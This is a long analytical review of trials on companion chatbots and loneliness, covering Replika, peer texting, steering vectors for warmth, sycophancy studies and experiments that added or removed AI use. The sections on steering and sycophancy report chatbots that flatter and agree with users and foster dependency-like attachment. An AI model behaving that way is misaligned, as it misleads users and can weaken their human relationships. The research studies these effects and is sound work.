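This is one of the few direct tests of whether vulnerability changes a companion chatbot's effect, but it is weak. With groups of 31 and 47, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.65 SD or more. Participants also rated for themselves how much the chatbot had affected them, and the scoring ignored whether the effect was good or bad, so a person who found Replika slightly harmful got the same score as one who found it slightly helpful. The scores would therefore not have shown a difference if vulnerable people had split evenly between harm and benefit while the others all benefited.

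### The path through seeing the chatbot as human

Wanting company predicted anthropomorphism (r = 0.40), although loneliness had not. People who anthropomorphized Replika more also reported a greater social impact (r = 0.52). Guingrich and Graziano combined these links in a mediation model, in which people who want company see the chatbot as more human and therefore feel more affected by it. The indirect effect was 0.16 (95% CI 0.03 to 0.33), a little over half of the total association between wanting company and reported impact.

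The researchers write that this finding "may be cause for concern", but the reported impacts were mostly favorable. People who anthropomorphized Replika more were more likely to say it had helped their relationships, with a correlation of 0.71 by day 21. Anthropomorphism was not significantly linked to scores on a separate social health questionnaire, so the reported benefit may have been an impression rather than a change in anyone's social life. People who like a chatbot may be more inclined to describe it as humanlike and to credit it with helping them.

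Participants anthropomorphized even the word games a little, and those who did so more reported a greater social impact, with almost the same coefficient as for Replika (0.31 and 0.30). But wanting company predicted anthropomorphism only for Replika (0.54, compared with 0.08 for the games). These results give some reason to think that a person's wish for company matters more than loneliness itself, but the researchers did not randomly assign either that wish or anthropomorphism, so the causal order remains a guess.

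An exploratory analysis found that people with more mental health problems anthropomorphized Replika more. But it kept 20 of 29 possible predictors using data from only 78 people, and mental health was not among the six predictors kept by a more conservative method.

Four weeks after the trial, 62% of the word-game group said they had continued playing, while 22% of the chatbot group said they had continued using the chatbot, a difference of 40 percentage points (25 to 55). Replika was thus less habit-forming than Wordle for the average participant. This is reassuring about casual use, but few people would call a daily crossword habit emotional dependence, and the survey did not measure whether people felt distress without their chatbot. Six of the 65 chatbot users who replied were still using Replika, and the group average cannot show whether any of them had come to rely on it.

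### Two weeks with a chatbot, a fellow student or a diary

A longer trial by Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues, published in 2026, included a human alternative. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, the team randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text a fellow student, text a supportive chatbot called Sam, or write one sentence a day about their day. The researchers measured loneliness with the UCLA scale before the trial and on day 15.

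Li's team tried to make the chatbot, Sam, an ideal friend. Li told Hepburn in *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?* that Sam remembered earlier conversations, asked follow-up questions, responded encouragingly to good news and wrote like another first-year student. Loneliness fell by about 2% in both the chatbot and diary groups, and by about 9% among students who texted each other, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Only the students who texted each other ended up significantly less lonely than the diary group.

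These percentages can't be converted directly into standard deviations (SD) because they depend on where the scale starts. A 3-point fall is 7.5% of a score of 40 on a version of the UCLA scale that starts at 20, but 15% of the equivalent score of 20 on a version that starts at zero. With about 100 students per group, the trial could reliably detect a difference of about 0.4 SD or more between two groups, or 0.27 SD after a typical adjustment for starting scores. Sam could have had a smaller benefit that the trial missed. The result also doesn't show that the chatbot did harm, and UBC reports that the researchers themselves were cautious on this point.

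The human partners had some advantages that had little to do with conversation. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, notes that the student pairs met briefly in person before texting. They also lived on the same campus and were going through the same change, and about a third exchanged contact details. The trial is therefore good evidence for introducing new students to each other, but weaker evidence that texting any stranger works better than texting a chatbot.

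Most of the students were not very lonely at the start of the trial. Dunn told UBC that a chatbot might be more valuable to people with fewer opportunities to meet others, such as isolated older adults. The trial could hardly test this hypothesis, that social opportunity moderates a chatbot's value, because its participants were students with many peers around them.

When the researchers left the chat rooms open for another week, 33% of the student pairs continued, compared with 14% of the chatbot group and 3% of the diary group. A chatbot seems easier to give up than Wordle or a new acquaintance but harder to give up than a diary, so the choice of comparison again affects the conclusion.

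### How relief can fail to last

Students felt less negative after talking to Sam than after writing in the diary, but talking to Sam did not reduce their loneliness more than the diary did. Li described the chatbot to Hepburn as a "digital painkiller", which eases a symptom for a while. Negative mood and loneliness are also different, so a conversation can calm someone after a bad day without giving them friends to eat with.

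A person may feel less lonely after every session and still give the same answer two weeks later on a questionnaire about how often they generally feel left out. Suppose a session lowers loneliness by 6 points, about what De Freitas and colleagues found, and the relief lasts two of the person's 16 waking hours. Average loneliness over the day then falls by 0.75 points. The SD in their week-long study was about 30 points, so the fall is 0.025 SD, far too small for any of these trials to detect.

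Unchanged scores over two or three weeks do not rule out a slow benefit or a slow harm. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), a panel study by Dunigan Folk and Dunn, followed people for a year.

### Whether people also need to give support

Li's team suspects that Sam did no better than a fellow student because it didn't give the students the chance to support someone else. They used a GPT model to rate about 2,000 daily conversations and found that Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so Sam should have done better if receiving support were enough. But the students expressed less empathy toward Sam than toward each other.

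The ratings fit the explanation but do not establish it. Growing friendship may have led to empathy rather than the reverse, since people care more about someone they have started to like. Petrova also points to social capital, the practical benefits of knowing people, because a fellow student, unlike Sam, can invite someone to a study group. Longer versions of the UCLA scale include questions about people's social networks, so one new friend could lower the score even if no one gave support.

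In the 15-minute experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, a chatbot lowered loneliness by about as much as a human partner, whom participants could support in return. This is slight evidence that people don't need to give support to feel less lonely in the short term. However, the groups were small, and giving support may matter only once people know each other.

A direct test would vary who gives support while keeping the partner the same. Researchers could randomly assign some student pairs to take turns discussing their problems and others to have one student always talk and the other always listen. If giving support is what reduces loneliness, the listeners should become less lonely than the talkers. In a second trial, a chatbot could ask for advice about invented problems, which would show whether the recipient has to be a real person.

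### Support that people chose and support they were assigned

In all three projects, the researchers decided who would talk to a chatbot. Outside experiments, people mostly decide for themselves, which may change how they experience the conversation. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, 2026) let participants choose between an empathetic reply from a person and one from AI. Participants chose the person 57% to 62% of the time, according to Michael Inzlicht's website, but those who chose AI rated the replies they received more highly. Because everyone received what they had chosen, the higher ratings could have come from better replies or from the kind of person who chooses AI.

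Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with a chatbot or a human stranger. About two-thirds chose the chatbot. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other, regardless of their choice, and told them which it was before a five-minute text conversation. The analysis covers 944 people in two experiments, one with GPT-4o and one with Claude Opus 4.6.

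Among people who had chosen AI, those who got it rated their partner's empathy 0.72 points higher than those who got a human (95% CI 0.49 to 0.95), and their satisfaction was 1.22 points higher (0.96 to 1.48). Among people who had chosen a human, AI had no significant advantage in empathy, enjoyment or the wish to continue. However, those who got AI were 0.52 points more satisfied than those who got a human (0.12 to 0.92), so the paper's title slightly overstates the result. Shi and colleagues found a significant interaction between choice and partner for all four ratings.

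People who wanted AI and got a human rated the human about as highly as people who had wanted a human, so disappointment alone doesn't explain the pattern. An automated analysis also found the same level of empathy in the chatbot's messages whether or not the person had chosen it. Participants who chose AI already saw it as much less judgmental than a human, and that belief may have made equally empathetic messages more comforting. The experiments do not show that choosing improves a conversation, because people who preferred AI differed from the others before they chose.

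Preferences also changed with experience. After the conversation, 70.1% of people assigned to AI said they would choose it next time, compared with 45.5% of those assigned to a human. Shi and colleagues found a similar shift in new data from the 981 participants in the four-week ChatGPT trial. In the group given personal prompts, the share who would choose AI to discuss personal issues rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3%. The share choosing AI barely changed in the group given non-personal prompts. The topic of conversation affected whom people said they would confide in, but had no clear effect on loneliness or socializing. It is unknown whether participants later acted on these preferences.

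These experiments did not measure whether choice also affects loneliness. If it does, trials that assign everyone to a chatbot may underestimate the chatbot's effect on willing users. At the start of the ChatGPT trial, 25.4% of participants said they would choose AI for personal issues. If a companion lowered loneliness by 0.20 SD in those people and had no effect on anyone else, the average effect in a trial that assigned it to everyone would be 0.05 SD, too small to detect reliably even with 8,000 participants.

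A preference for chatbots could also be mistaken for vulnerability to them. If lonely people are more likely to want a chatbot, and people who want one respond more strongly to it, loneliness will look like a moderator even if it makes no difference among people with the same preference. Researchers could check this by asking participants before randomization which activity they prefer, assigning activities regardless of their answers, and including both preference and loneliness in the analysis.

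## Trials that varied how warm or agreeable the chatbot was

In the trials with word games, diaries and human partners, everyone in the chatbot group talked to much the same chatbot. De Freitas and colleagues compared a caring chatbot with a formal one, but only for 15 minutes. Two later projects randomly assigned people to different versions of a chatbot for three or four weeks. One varied how warm the chatbot was, and the other varied how readily it agreed with people.

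### Turning warmth up and down inside a model

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied "relationship-seeking" chatbots, which joke, express emotions, claim experiences of their own and show an interest in the relationship. If someone mentions a bad day, a relationship-seeking chatbot might reply that it has been worrying about them, while a relationship-avoiding one might offer a short list of suggestions. "Warm" and "reserved" are shorthand for the two.

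The researchers controlled this behavior with a steering vector. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and between layers it represents each piece of text as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations at one layer while the model is running:

new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

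λ (lambda) is the dose of the vector. The model gets one full copy at λ = 1 and half a copy at 0.5, and it behaves as usual at 0. A negative λ subtracts the vector, which makes the model more reserved.

The team used about 16,000 examples, each with a warm reply and a reserved reply to the same message. They adjusted the numbers in the vector until adding it made the warm reply more likely and subtracting it made the reserved reply more likely. They did not change the model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. A calibration study with 297 people confirmed that warmth rose steadily with λ and that the chatbot's answers remained coherent.

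Users can talk a chatbot out of an instruction to be warm. When Kirk and colleagues simulated users who asked for a less friendly style, the warmth of instructed chatbots fell by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, while that of steered versions of Llama changed by less than 0.25 points. The ChatGPT trial by MIT and OpenAI used written instructions to create its "neutral" and "engaging" voices, so participants may have been able to undo part of the difference between them.

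### A month of warm or reserved conversation

In the main trial, 2,026 British adults talked to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five doses (λ = −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1). They also randomized whether people discussed personal and emotional matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Memory made little difference to most outcomes.

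The table shows average differences, on scales from 0 to 100, between the two warm doses and the two reserved ones, and between emotional and political topics. Differences marked "n.s." were not statistically significant.

| Outcome | Warm minus reserved | Emotional minus political |
|---|---|---|
| Likeable | 7.4 | 2.1 |
| Engaging | 5.4 | 0.6 (n.s.) |
| Helpful | 0.2 (n.s.) | −4.3 |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | 10.3 | 3.5 |
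| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 | 1.9 (n.s.) |
| Reliance on the chatbot | 2.7 | 8.6 |
| Comfort with sharing personal information | 2.5 | 6.7 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | 5.8 | 7.4 |

People liked the warm chatbots more and became more attached to them, but did not find them more helpful. Liking and attachment both peaked at λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1, perhaps because strong displays of emotion from a machine put people off. Similarly, participants in the American sample of *CompanionSim* (2026; n = 628) rated chatbots instructed to act like companions as slightly less likable and less trustworthy than other chatbots, especially when the companion chatbots made claims about their relationship with the user.

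Making a very warm chatbot somewhat cooler might not reduce attachment, because lowering λ from 1 to 0.5 increased it. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that the median 2025 model was about as warm as Llama at λ = 0.27. Making such a model slightly warmer would probably have increased attachment.

The higher reliance after emotional conversations seems to contradict the ChatGPT trial, in which people given personal prompts ended up slightly less dependent. The way reliance was measured explains some of the difference. Reliance here included acting on the chatbot's advice and wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions, and people who spent a month debating topics such as tax policy would have received little advice to act on. Sadness when conversations ended is a fairer comparison, and it did not differ clearly between topics.

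### Liking the chatbot less and missing it more

After the first session, people rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the reserved ones. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the warm chatbots and grew to like the reserved ones. Sadness at the end of conversations rose by 1.9 points a week on average, and faster with warmer chatbots. Most of this increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access.

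Kirk and colleagues compare this pattern to addiction, in which people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. They classified 23.4% of participants as showing signs of "dependency formation", meaning that their liking for the chatbot fell while their sadness at parting from it rose. They estimate that giving 20 people a warm chatbot instead of a reserved one produces one additional person with this profile. The estimate rises to one in 12 when people discuss emotional topics with a warm chatbot instead of politics with a reserved one.

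The classification behind those figures depends only on the direction of each trend, so a person whose ratings barely changed could have the same profile as someone in real distress. A separate analysis of the size of the changes did find a larger gap between wanting and liking under the companion-like conditions. Still, being sorry to lose a daily conversation partner is much milder than emotional dependence, and it is ordinary to enjoy something new less after a month.

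The researchers also tested attachment through behavior. At the end of the study, participants could leave immediately or stay, unpaid, to say goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% stayed. Moderately warm chatbots received the most goodbyes, but the warm and reserved groups did not differ significantly on average (p = 0.39). Many people said goodbye to the most reserved version, perhaps out of curiosity about how it would respond.

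### Mental health after the month

Participants answered questionnaires before and after the trial. The researchers combined the answers into two scores, one for emotional health (mainly depression, anxiety and well-being) and one for social health (mainly loneliness and social connectedness). Warmth had no clear effect on either. Compared with the reserved chatbots, the warm ones changed emotional health by −0.02 SD (95% CI −0.10 to 0.06) and social health by 0.05 SD (−0.04 to 0.13).

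This null result is much more precise than the one from the trial of Replika and word games. Over a month of short conversations, the average effect of warmth on these scores is unlikely to be much more than a tenth of an SD. However, the social health score, like the 20-item UCLA scale, covers people's social networks as well as the feeling of loneliness, so it could understate a change in that feeling.

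Warm chatbots improved people's mood during conversations by 2.9 points more than reserved ones, but this advantage shrank over the month. People who discussed emotional matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics (a difference of 0.09 SD, 0.02 to 0.17; p = 0.037). This could mean that a month of discussing emotional matters did some harm, or that discussing politics did some good.

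### Whether lonely or depressed participants responded differently

Kirk and colleagues list lonelier people among the users who were more susceptible to the chatbot's influence. Their evidence is that people with worse social health at the start expressed a stronger wish for AI companionship afterwards, by 3.2 points per SD. These people also found the chatbot less engaging, by 2.9 points per SD. Both figures are averages across all versions of the chatbot, so poor social health is a predictor here, not a moderator. The same is true of heavy AI use before the trial, which was associated with much higher reliance and sadness at parting.

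The researchers tested whether combining the two features most typical of companion apps, a warm chatbot and emotional topics, affected some people more than others. The characteristics they tested as moderators included both health scores from the start of the trial, which together covered loneliness, depression and anxiety. None of the 104 interaction effects remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

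That result makes very large differences less likely but does not rule out moderate ones. Only about one participant in five had both a warm chatbot and emotional topics. With roughly 1,800 people finishing, a single test could reliably detect a moderator only if the effect changed by at least about 0.16 SD for each SD of social health. Correcting for 104 tests raises this threshold to about 0.25 SD, which means the effect would have to differ by about 0.4 SD between the lonelier half of the sample and the rest. The comparison group also included people who discussed politics with a warm chatbot, which would make any effect of warmth harder to detect. The individual differences the researchers describe concern liking, attachment and beliefs about AI, not changes in mental health.

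### Separating agreement from warmth

The steering vector that made the chatbot friendlier also made it more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear. Llama's score on a standard sycophancy test rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. Both values are more extreme than any used in the trial, but the trend suggests that participants with warmer chatbots also got more agreement. They may have become attached partly because the chatbot agreed with them.

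*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five preregistered studies that directly varied how much the chatbot agreed with users, with 3,075 American adults and 12,766 conversations. The researchers gave GPT-4o the same instructions about tone in every condition. The sycophantic version supported the user's views and reasoning, while the neutral version offered several perspectives without taking sides. Because GPT-4o tends to agree by default, a second step removed affirming phrases from the neutral version's replies. This step may also have removed some warmth, so the studies probably did not fully separate agreement from warmth.

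Before testing the effects of agreement, the team asked 228 people what support they would want when discussing a personal problem. People wanted more understanding and care from someone close to them than from AI (a difference of 0.77 SD), and more recognition of their strengths (0.64 SD). They wanted practical advice about equally from both. In the next study, 391 people discussed a problem with one of the two chatbots. Those who used the sycophantic version felt that they received no more useful information, but more care (0.54 SD) and recognition (0.73 SD), the kinds of support that people in the first study wanted more from someone close to them.

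In a study of 592 people, participants named a friend, partner or relative they would normally ask for advice, then discussed their problem with a chatbot. After the sycophantic version, they expected that making this person understand them would take more effort (0.18 SD; p = 0.03). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26 SD; p = 0.002). The conversation with the other person had not taken place, so the study doesn't show that it actually became harder or that anyone avoided it.

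### Three weeks with a chatbot that agrees

In the longest study, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to the sycophantic chatbot, the neutral one, a challenging one that pointed out flaws in the user's reasoning, or no chatbot. The three chatbot groups had 12 conversations over three weeks, choosing from 16 topics in which the user had done or was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Uncritical agreement could do more damage in these conversations than in ordinary ones, so the results may overstate its effect in everyday use.

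People who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 on average on a 7-point scale, compared with 5.70 for people who used the neutral one (0.20 SD; adjusted p = 0.022). This is equivalent to about one person in five choosing an answer one step lower. The study found no sign that the sycophantic chatbot displaced time with other people, which was similar in the two groups (a difference of 0.03 SD).

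The researchers suggest that an agreeable chatbot raises the standard by which people judge their friends. In the neutral group, people felt 0.56 points more understood by other humans than by the chatbot, but in the sycophantic group the gap was 0.13 points. A mediation analysis attributed 41% of the difference in satisfaction to this narrower gap. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not randomly assign how understood people felt, and dissatisfaction with friends could make a chatbot seem more understanding. Another possible explanation is that the chatbot turned people against those they were complaining about. An additional study of 1,099 people found no such effect after one conversation, although 12 conversations might have one.

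The paper's title implies a clearer answer than the trial gives about whether the sycophantic chatbot lowered social satisfaction or the neutral one raised it. The group without a chatbot wasn't asked about social satisfaction, because those questions were in the surveys during the trial and that group completed only the first and last surveys. Satisfaction was also an exploratory outcome, and the main outcomes were mostly null. The sycophantic chatbot did not significantly change how well people felt other humans understood them, how willing they were to admit they might be wrong, or how favorably they rated themselves compared with others. The three chatbots also did not differ in their effects on emotional well-being.

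The exception among the main outcomes was whom people would ask for advice. They still preferred friends and family to the chatbot, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a 7-point scale with the sycophantic version than with the neutral one (0.19 SD; adjusted p = 0.034).

### Which chatbot people preferred

In the last study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three unlabeled versions, in random order, and then chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely than others to say it understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging version to say it was easy to talk to. They were no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging chatbot more often called its advice objective.

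Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that letting users choose a style would probably not be enough to protect them. But each conversation in this study had only three exchanges, and in the British trial the appeal of warm chatbots faded within a month. People who had used all three versions for several weeks might choose differently.

### Social ties as a possible moderator

Ibrahim and colleagues do not list loneliness, depression or anxiety among their moderators. The closest is the strength of a person's social network, which did not significantly moderate any of the main outcomes in the three-week study. In the study of expected effort, closeness to the chosen friend, partner or relative made no significant difference either. The effects in that study were slightly larger when people had named a friend or relative instead of a romantic partner (0.21 SD for effort, compared with 0.18 SD in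 the whole sample), but this is weak evidence that having a partner is protective.

The researchers take these results to mean that sycophancy affects ordinary users and not only isolated ones, but the studies were too small to settle that. If the four groups in the three-week study were equal in size, about 680 people had either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot. With that many people, the study could reliably detect a difference in effect between those with weaker and stronger networks only if it was at least about 0.43 SD, more than twice the average effects the study found. Having a weak network is also different from being lonely, and the moderator tests covered only the main outcomes, which did not include social satisfaction.

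### The dose of a behavior and the dose of time

Both projects randomly assigned the chatbot's behavior, so researchers can attribute the differences between groups to warmth or agreement. Neither project randomly assigned chatbot users in the same trial to different amounts of use. Everyone in the British trial had the same schedule, and their daily conversations totaled at most about three and a half hours over the month.

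Kirk and colleagues also recruited 1,506 people from the same pool who had one conversation and returned a month later. Of these, 28% chose to say goodbye to the chatbot, compared with 44% of those who had conversed with it for a month. People who had discussed politics for a month had better emotional health than people who had discussed it once (by 0.16 SD), while for emotional topics there was no difference. This suggests that emotional conversations did no harm and political ones helped, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them, so the two samples may have differed in other ways, such as their willingness to commit to a daily task.

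The trends within the main trial are also hard to attribute to chatbot use. Sadness at parting rose in every group, but the passage of time or the approaching end of the study could explain that. These explanations don't account for the finding that sadness rose faster with warmer chatbots, because people were randomly assigned to warm or reserved chatbots and went through the same four weeks. The trial cannot show what would have happened if the same people had talked for an hour a day, or for a year.

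How long someone has had an AI account may be a more relevant measure of time than minutes of use per day. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports an experiment in which people stopped using AI. The effect on loneliness was larger among people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer, but it did not depend on how long they had previously used AI each day.

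## Experiments that added or removed AI use in daily life

Two experiments from 2026 changed how much people used AI, whereas the trials of warm and agreeable chatbots changed how the chatbot behaved. In France, researchers asked people to add a daily personal conversation with AI. In the United States, a team at Stanford University and two other universities paid regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks. In both experiments, the group that used AI more ended up lonelier.

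### One personal conversation a day

*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) reports the French trial, which had 12,365 participants according to the Fortune article *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The researchers asked a randomly chosen half to have at least one conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice. According to the instructions in the trial's *Questionnaire*, participants were to talk about their personal lives, such as their day, feelings, goals or worries, for any length of time. Anyone new to AI could watch a short video showing how to use it.

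The other half carried on as usual but noted each day whether they had discussed anything personal with an AI, so both groups kept a similar record. The daily note may also have prompted some people in the comparison group to confide in a chatbot, which would make the difference between the groups smaller. The researchers never saw any conversations, so they relied on participants to count the days they had talked to an AI.

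Participants answered the same questions before and after the 28 days, with small changes in wording. The main outcomes were life satisfaction, loneliness (the UCLA-3 and a single question), and how happy and how depressed people had felt the day before. The study measured depression with only one question, answered from 0 to 10, so a higher average means that people felt more depressed that day, but not necessarily that more of them would have reached the usual threshold on the PHQ-9. Participants also reported how many lunches and dinners they ate alone in the past week, and how often they met friends or relatives from outside their household.

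### Competing predictions and the results

In their analysis plan, Fréget and colleagues described two ways the conversations might affect people's feelings and two ways they might affect their social lives.

| Mechanism | How it would work | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Talking helps people to reflect on their concerns | Less loneliness and depression, higher life satisfaction |
| Rumination | Talking keeps people's attention on their problems | More loneliness and depression, life satisfaction lower or unchanged |
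| Complement | People who cope better put more into their relationships | Fewer meals alone, more meetings with friends and relatives |
| Substitution | A chatbot is easier to talk to than a person | More meals alone, fewer meetings with friends and relatives |

People in the conversation group used AI much more for emotional and social purposes. They became lonelier and more depressed than the comparison group, were less satisfied with their lives, and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov adds that they spent less time with friends and family.

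The abstract reports the direction of these effects but not their size, and in a trial this large even a tiny effect can be statistically significant. The researchers planned the trial to detect an effect as small as 0.06 SD, or about 0.08 points on the UCLA-3, which is the change in the average if one person in twelve moves up one step on one question. The trial is strong evidence that the average effect was not a benefit, but an adverse effect could still be too small for most people to notice.

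This also means the French result doesn't contradict the null result from the trial of Replika and word games, which was far too small to detect an effect of 0.06 SD.

The results fit the rumination and substitution mechanisms but do not confirm either. The rumination mechanism, as the researchers describe it, could explain almost any decline in well-being, and they did not measure whether people ruminated. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that a conversation with AI "may reinforce grievances or prolong rumination", leaving someone less inclined to go out or call a friend. In that case, rumination would come before isolation. People could equally have seen less of others because they had already talked to a chatbot, and then felt lonely.

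The extra dinners eaten alone are useful evidence because people can count dinners more easily than rate a feeling. *Les Malheurs du dîneur solitaire* (Prati and Senik, 2026) found in French surveys that the number of meals people shared was strongly correlated with life satisfaction, happiness, depression and loneliness. But a correlation does not show which comes first, and the trial measured dinners and feelings in the same final survey, so some people may have eaten alone because they already felt low.

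### Pleasant conversations and lonelier people

Osmonbekov reports that participants in the conversation group rated their personal conversations with AI as pleasant, and on average more pleasant than the comparison group rated theirs. That comparison is weaker than the others because only people who had such conversations could rate them. The raters in the comparison group had decided to talk to an AI without being asked, while many in the conversation group were following instructions.

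The article also claims that participants thought the conversations had gone better than they would have with a human, but the questionnaire has no question about this. Participants reported how pleasant the conversations were and, if they had discussed a conflict, whether the AI had taken their side or the other person's.

A person can enjoy a conversation with a chatbot and still end the month lonelier. In the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, a chatbot briefly relieved loneliness, but people seemed no less lonely before the next day's session. The French trial suggests that something in the hours or weeks after a conversation can more than offset the relief.

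The effect may not be specific to AI. The comparison group in the French trial had no new activity, so the trial can't separate the effect of a chatbot from the effect of examining one's feelings and worries every day for a month. A group that wrote about their lives on paper for a few minutes a day would have helped to separate the two. In the trial of new university students described by UBC, a chatbot was no better or worse for loneliness than writing a sentence a day in a diary.

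Being assigned to talk to AI may also have contributed. Shi and colleagues found that people who wanted to talk to AI rated its empathy above a human's, while people who preferred a human did not. The French trial asked everyone in the conversation group to confide in AI, whether they wanted to or not, and some probably found it a chore. Its results are therefore a better guide to what would happen if doctors or governments recommended daily chatbot conversations to everyone than to what happens to people who seek them out.

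### The planned test of starting loneliness

Fréget and colleagues planned to test whether the effect differed between people with high and low loneliness at the start, using a UCLA-3 score of 5 as the dividing line. They also named remote work, gender, age and relationship status as moderators. For each moderator, they planned to add an interaction with assignment to their main regression, which adjusted for the starting score. They did not list depression as a moderator, although they asked about it in the first survey.

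Few chatbot trials have had enough participants for such a test, but the cutoff used to separate lonelier participants from the rest limits what it can detect. A person who answers "sometimes" to two of the three questions and "very rarely" to the other scores 5, so the lonelier group includes many people with only mild loneliness. If the conversations increased loneliness by 0.20 SD among the loneliest tenth of the sample and 0.05 SD among everyone else, and the cutoff split the sample into equal halves, the average effect would be 0.08 SD in the lonelier half and 0.05 SD in the other. Even this trial would probably miss that difference.

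### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues instead asked people to stop using AI. Zhao told Dolan (2026), in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*, that many experiments had already asked people to start using it. By the time the team planned theirs, Zhao said, assistants were common and the effects of an established habit seemed more important.

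The 625 participants were American adults who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned 306 of them to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the team checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. Participants completed five main or interim surveys, 11 short daily surveys about their mood, work and social contact, and a follow-up survey two weeks after the break.

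Most of these people (84.4%) used AI most often for productivity, and about a fifth had never used it for anything social. Relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations the team collected. The French trial added conversations of this kind, which most of these Americans rarely had with AI.

The table compares the effects of a 14-day break with those of a one-day break. A positive number means the 14-day group scored higher.

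| Outcome | Effect (SD) | p |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the break | −0.10 | 0.03 |
| Social support | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Frequency of in-person contact | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Satisfaction with social contact | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Daily number of social contacts | 0.15 | 0.007 |
| Daily time spent socializing | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 | 0.58 |
| Loneliness two weeks after the break | −0.16 | 0.02 |

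The break reduced loneliness slightly, by 0.10 SD (95% confidence interval roughly 0.01 to 0.19), which would move a person of average loneliness to about the 46th percentile. It had no significant effect on emotional state or general well-being while it lasted or two weeks later.

The larger estimate for loneliness at the follow-up is not good evidence that the benefit grew. Its confidence interval, about −0.30 to −0.03 SD, covers most of the earlier one, and the researchers calculated the two estimates differently. For the break, they used all the surveys together, while for the follow-up they compared that survey alone with the starting scores.

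### How a tool could take the place of people

Zhao and colleagues propose that AI can displace human contact when people use it for ordinary tasks, as well as in the more familiar case where someone talks to a chatbot instead of seeing friends. Someone who gets a recipe from ChatGPT doesn't call a parent to ask for one, and someone who uses it to develop an idea doesn't go to a colleague's desk, so both miss a conversation they would otherwise have had.

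AI could instead increase socializing by saving time that people then spend with others. If so, taking AI away should have increased working time and reduced socializing. Socializing increased, and working time did not change significantly, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest change either way. The gap in daily time spent socializing widened by 0.024 SD a day, or about 0.3 SD over two weeks. The increase may have been gradual because people need time to arrange to see one another, but this does not explain why they chose to do so.

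Participants' own accounts only modestly support the idea that they had been asking AI instead of people. At the end, the researchers asked the 14-day group how their social interactions had changed. A language model sorted the answers by theme, and 41.5% described an improvement, 42.3% little or no change, and 8.8% a worse or mixed experience. Only 7.7% mentioned turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, while 18.8% said they had sought more contact in general and 9.2% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions. Some participants may have asked people more often without noticing, but a general decision to be more sociable would explain many of the answers equally well.

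Zhao and colleagues also tested whether social contact after one week accounted for lower loneliness at the end. The indirect effect was −0.025 SD (95% CI −0.057 to −0.001) through time spent socializing and −0.054 SD (−0.104 to −0.010) through satisfaction with social contact. Because they measured contact before the final loneliness score, the order of events is clearer than in the French trial. But they did not randomly assign contact, so something else could have improved both contact and loneliness. Being satisfied with social contact is also very similar to not feeling lonely, so a link between the two is hardly surprising.

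The follow-up is hard to explain by displacement, because if AI had been taking the place of people, loneliness should have risen again when participants resumed using AI. In self-reports, the 14-day group had not fully resumed, and still spent 0.43 SD less time with AI than the other group. But the ChatGPT records that 326 participants shared showed no significant difference between the groups in messages, sessions or time.

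The records cover only ChatGPT and are too variable to rule out a real difference, so they don't prove the self-reports wrong. People may also have kept up contacts they had renewed during the break after they resumed using AI. A less favorable explanation is that people paid to give up AI overstated how much they had changed. If they overstated the change in their AI use, they might also have overstated the change in their loneliness.

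### Expectations, payment and dropout

Participants in a two-week break from AI know they are taking one. A participant who believes that technology isolates people may expect to feel better without it and answer accordingly. Dolan explains that the comparison group gave up AI for one day partly to make it harder for participants to guess the purpose of the study. This probably helped less over time, because only the 14-day group still had no access to AI while answering daily questions about their social lives.

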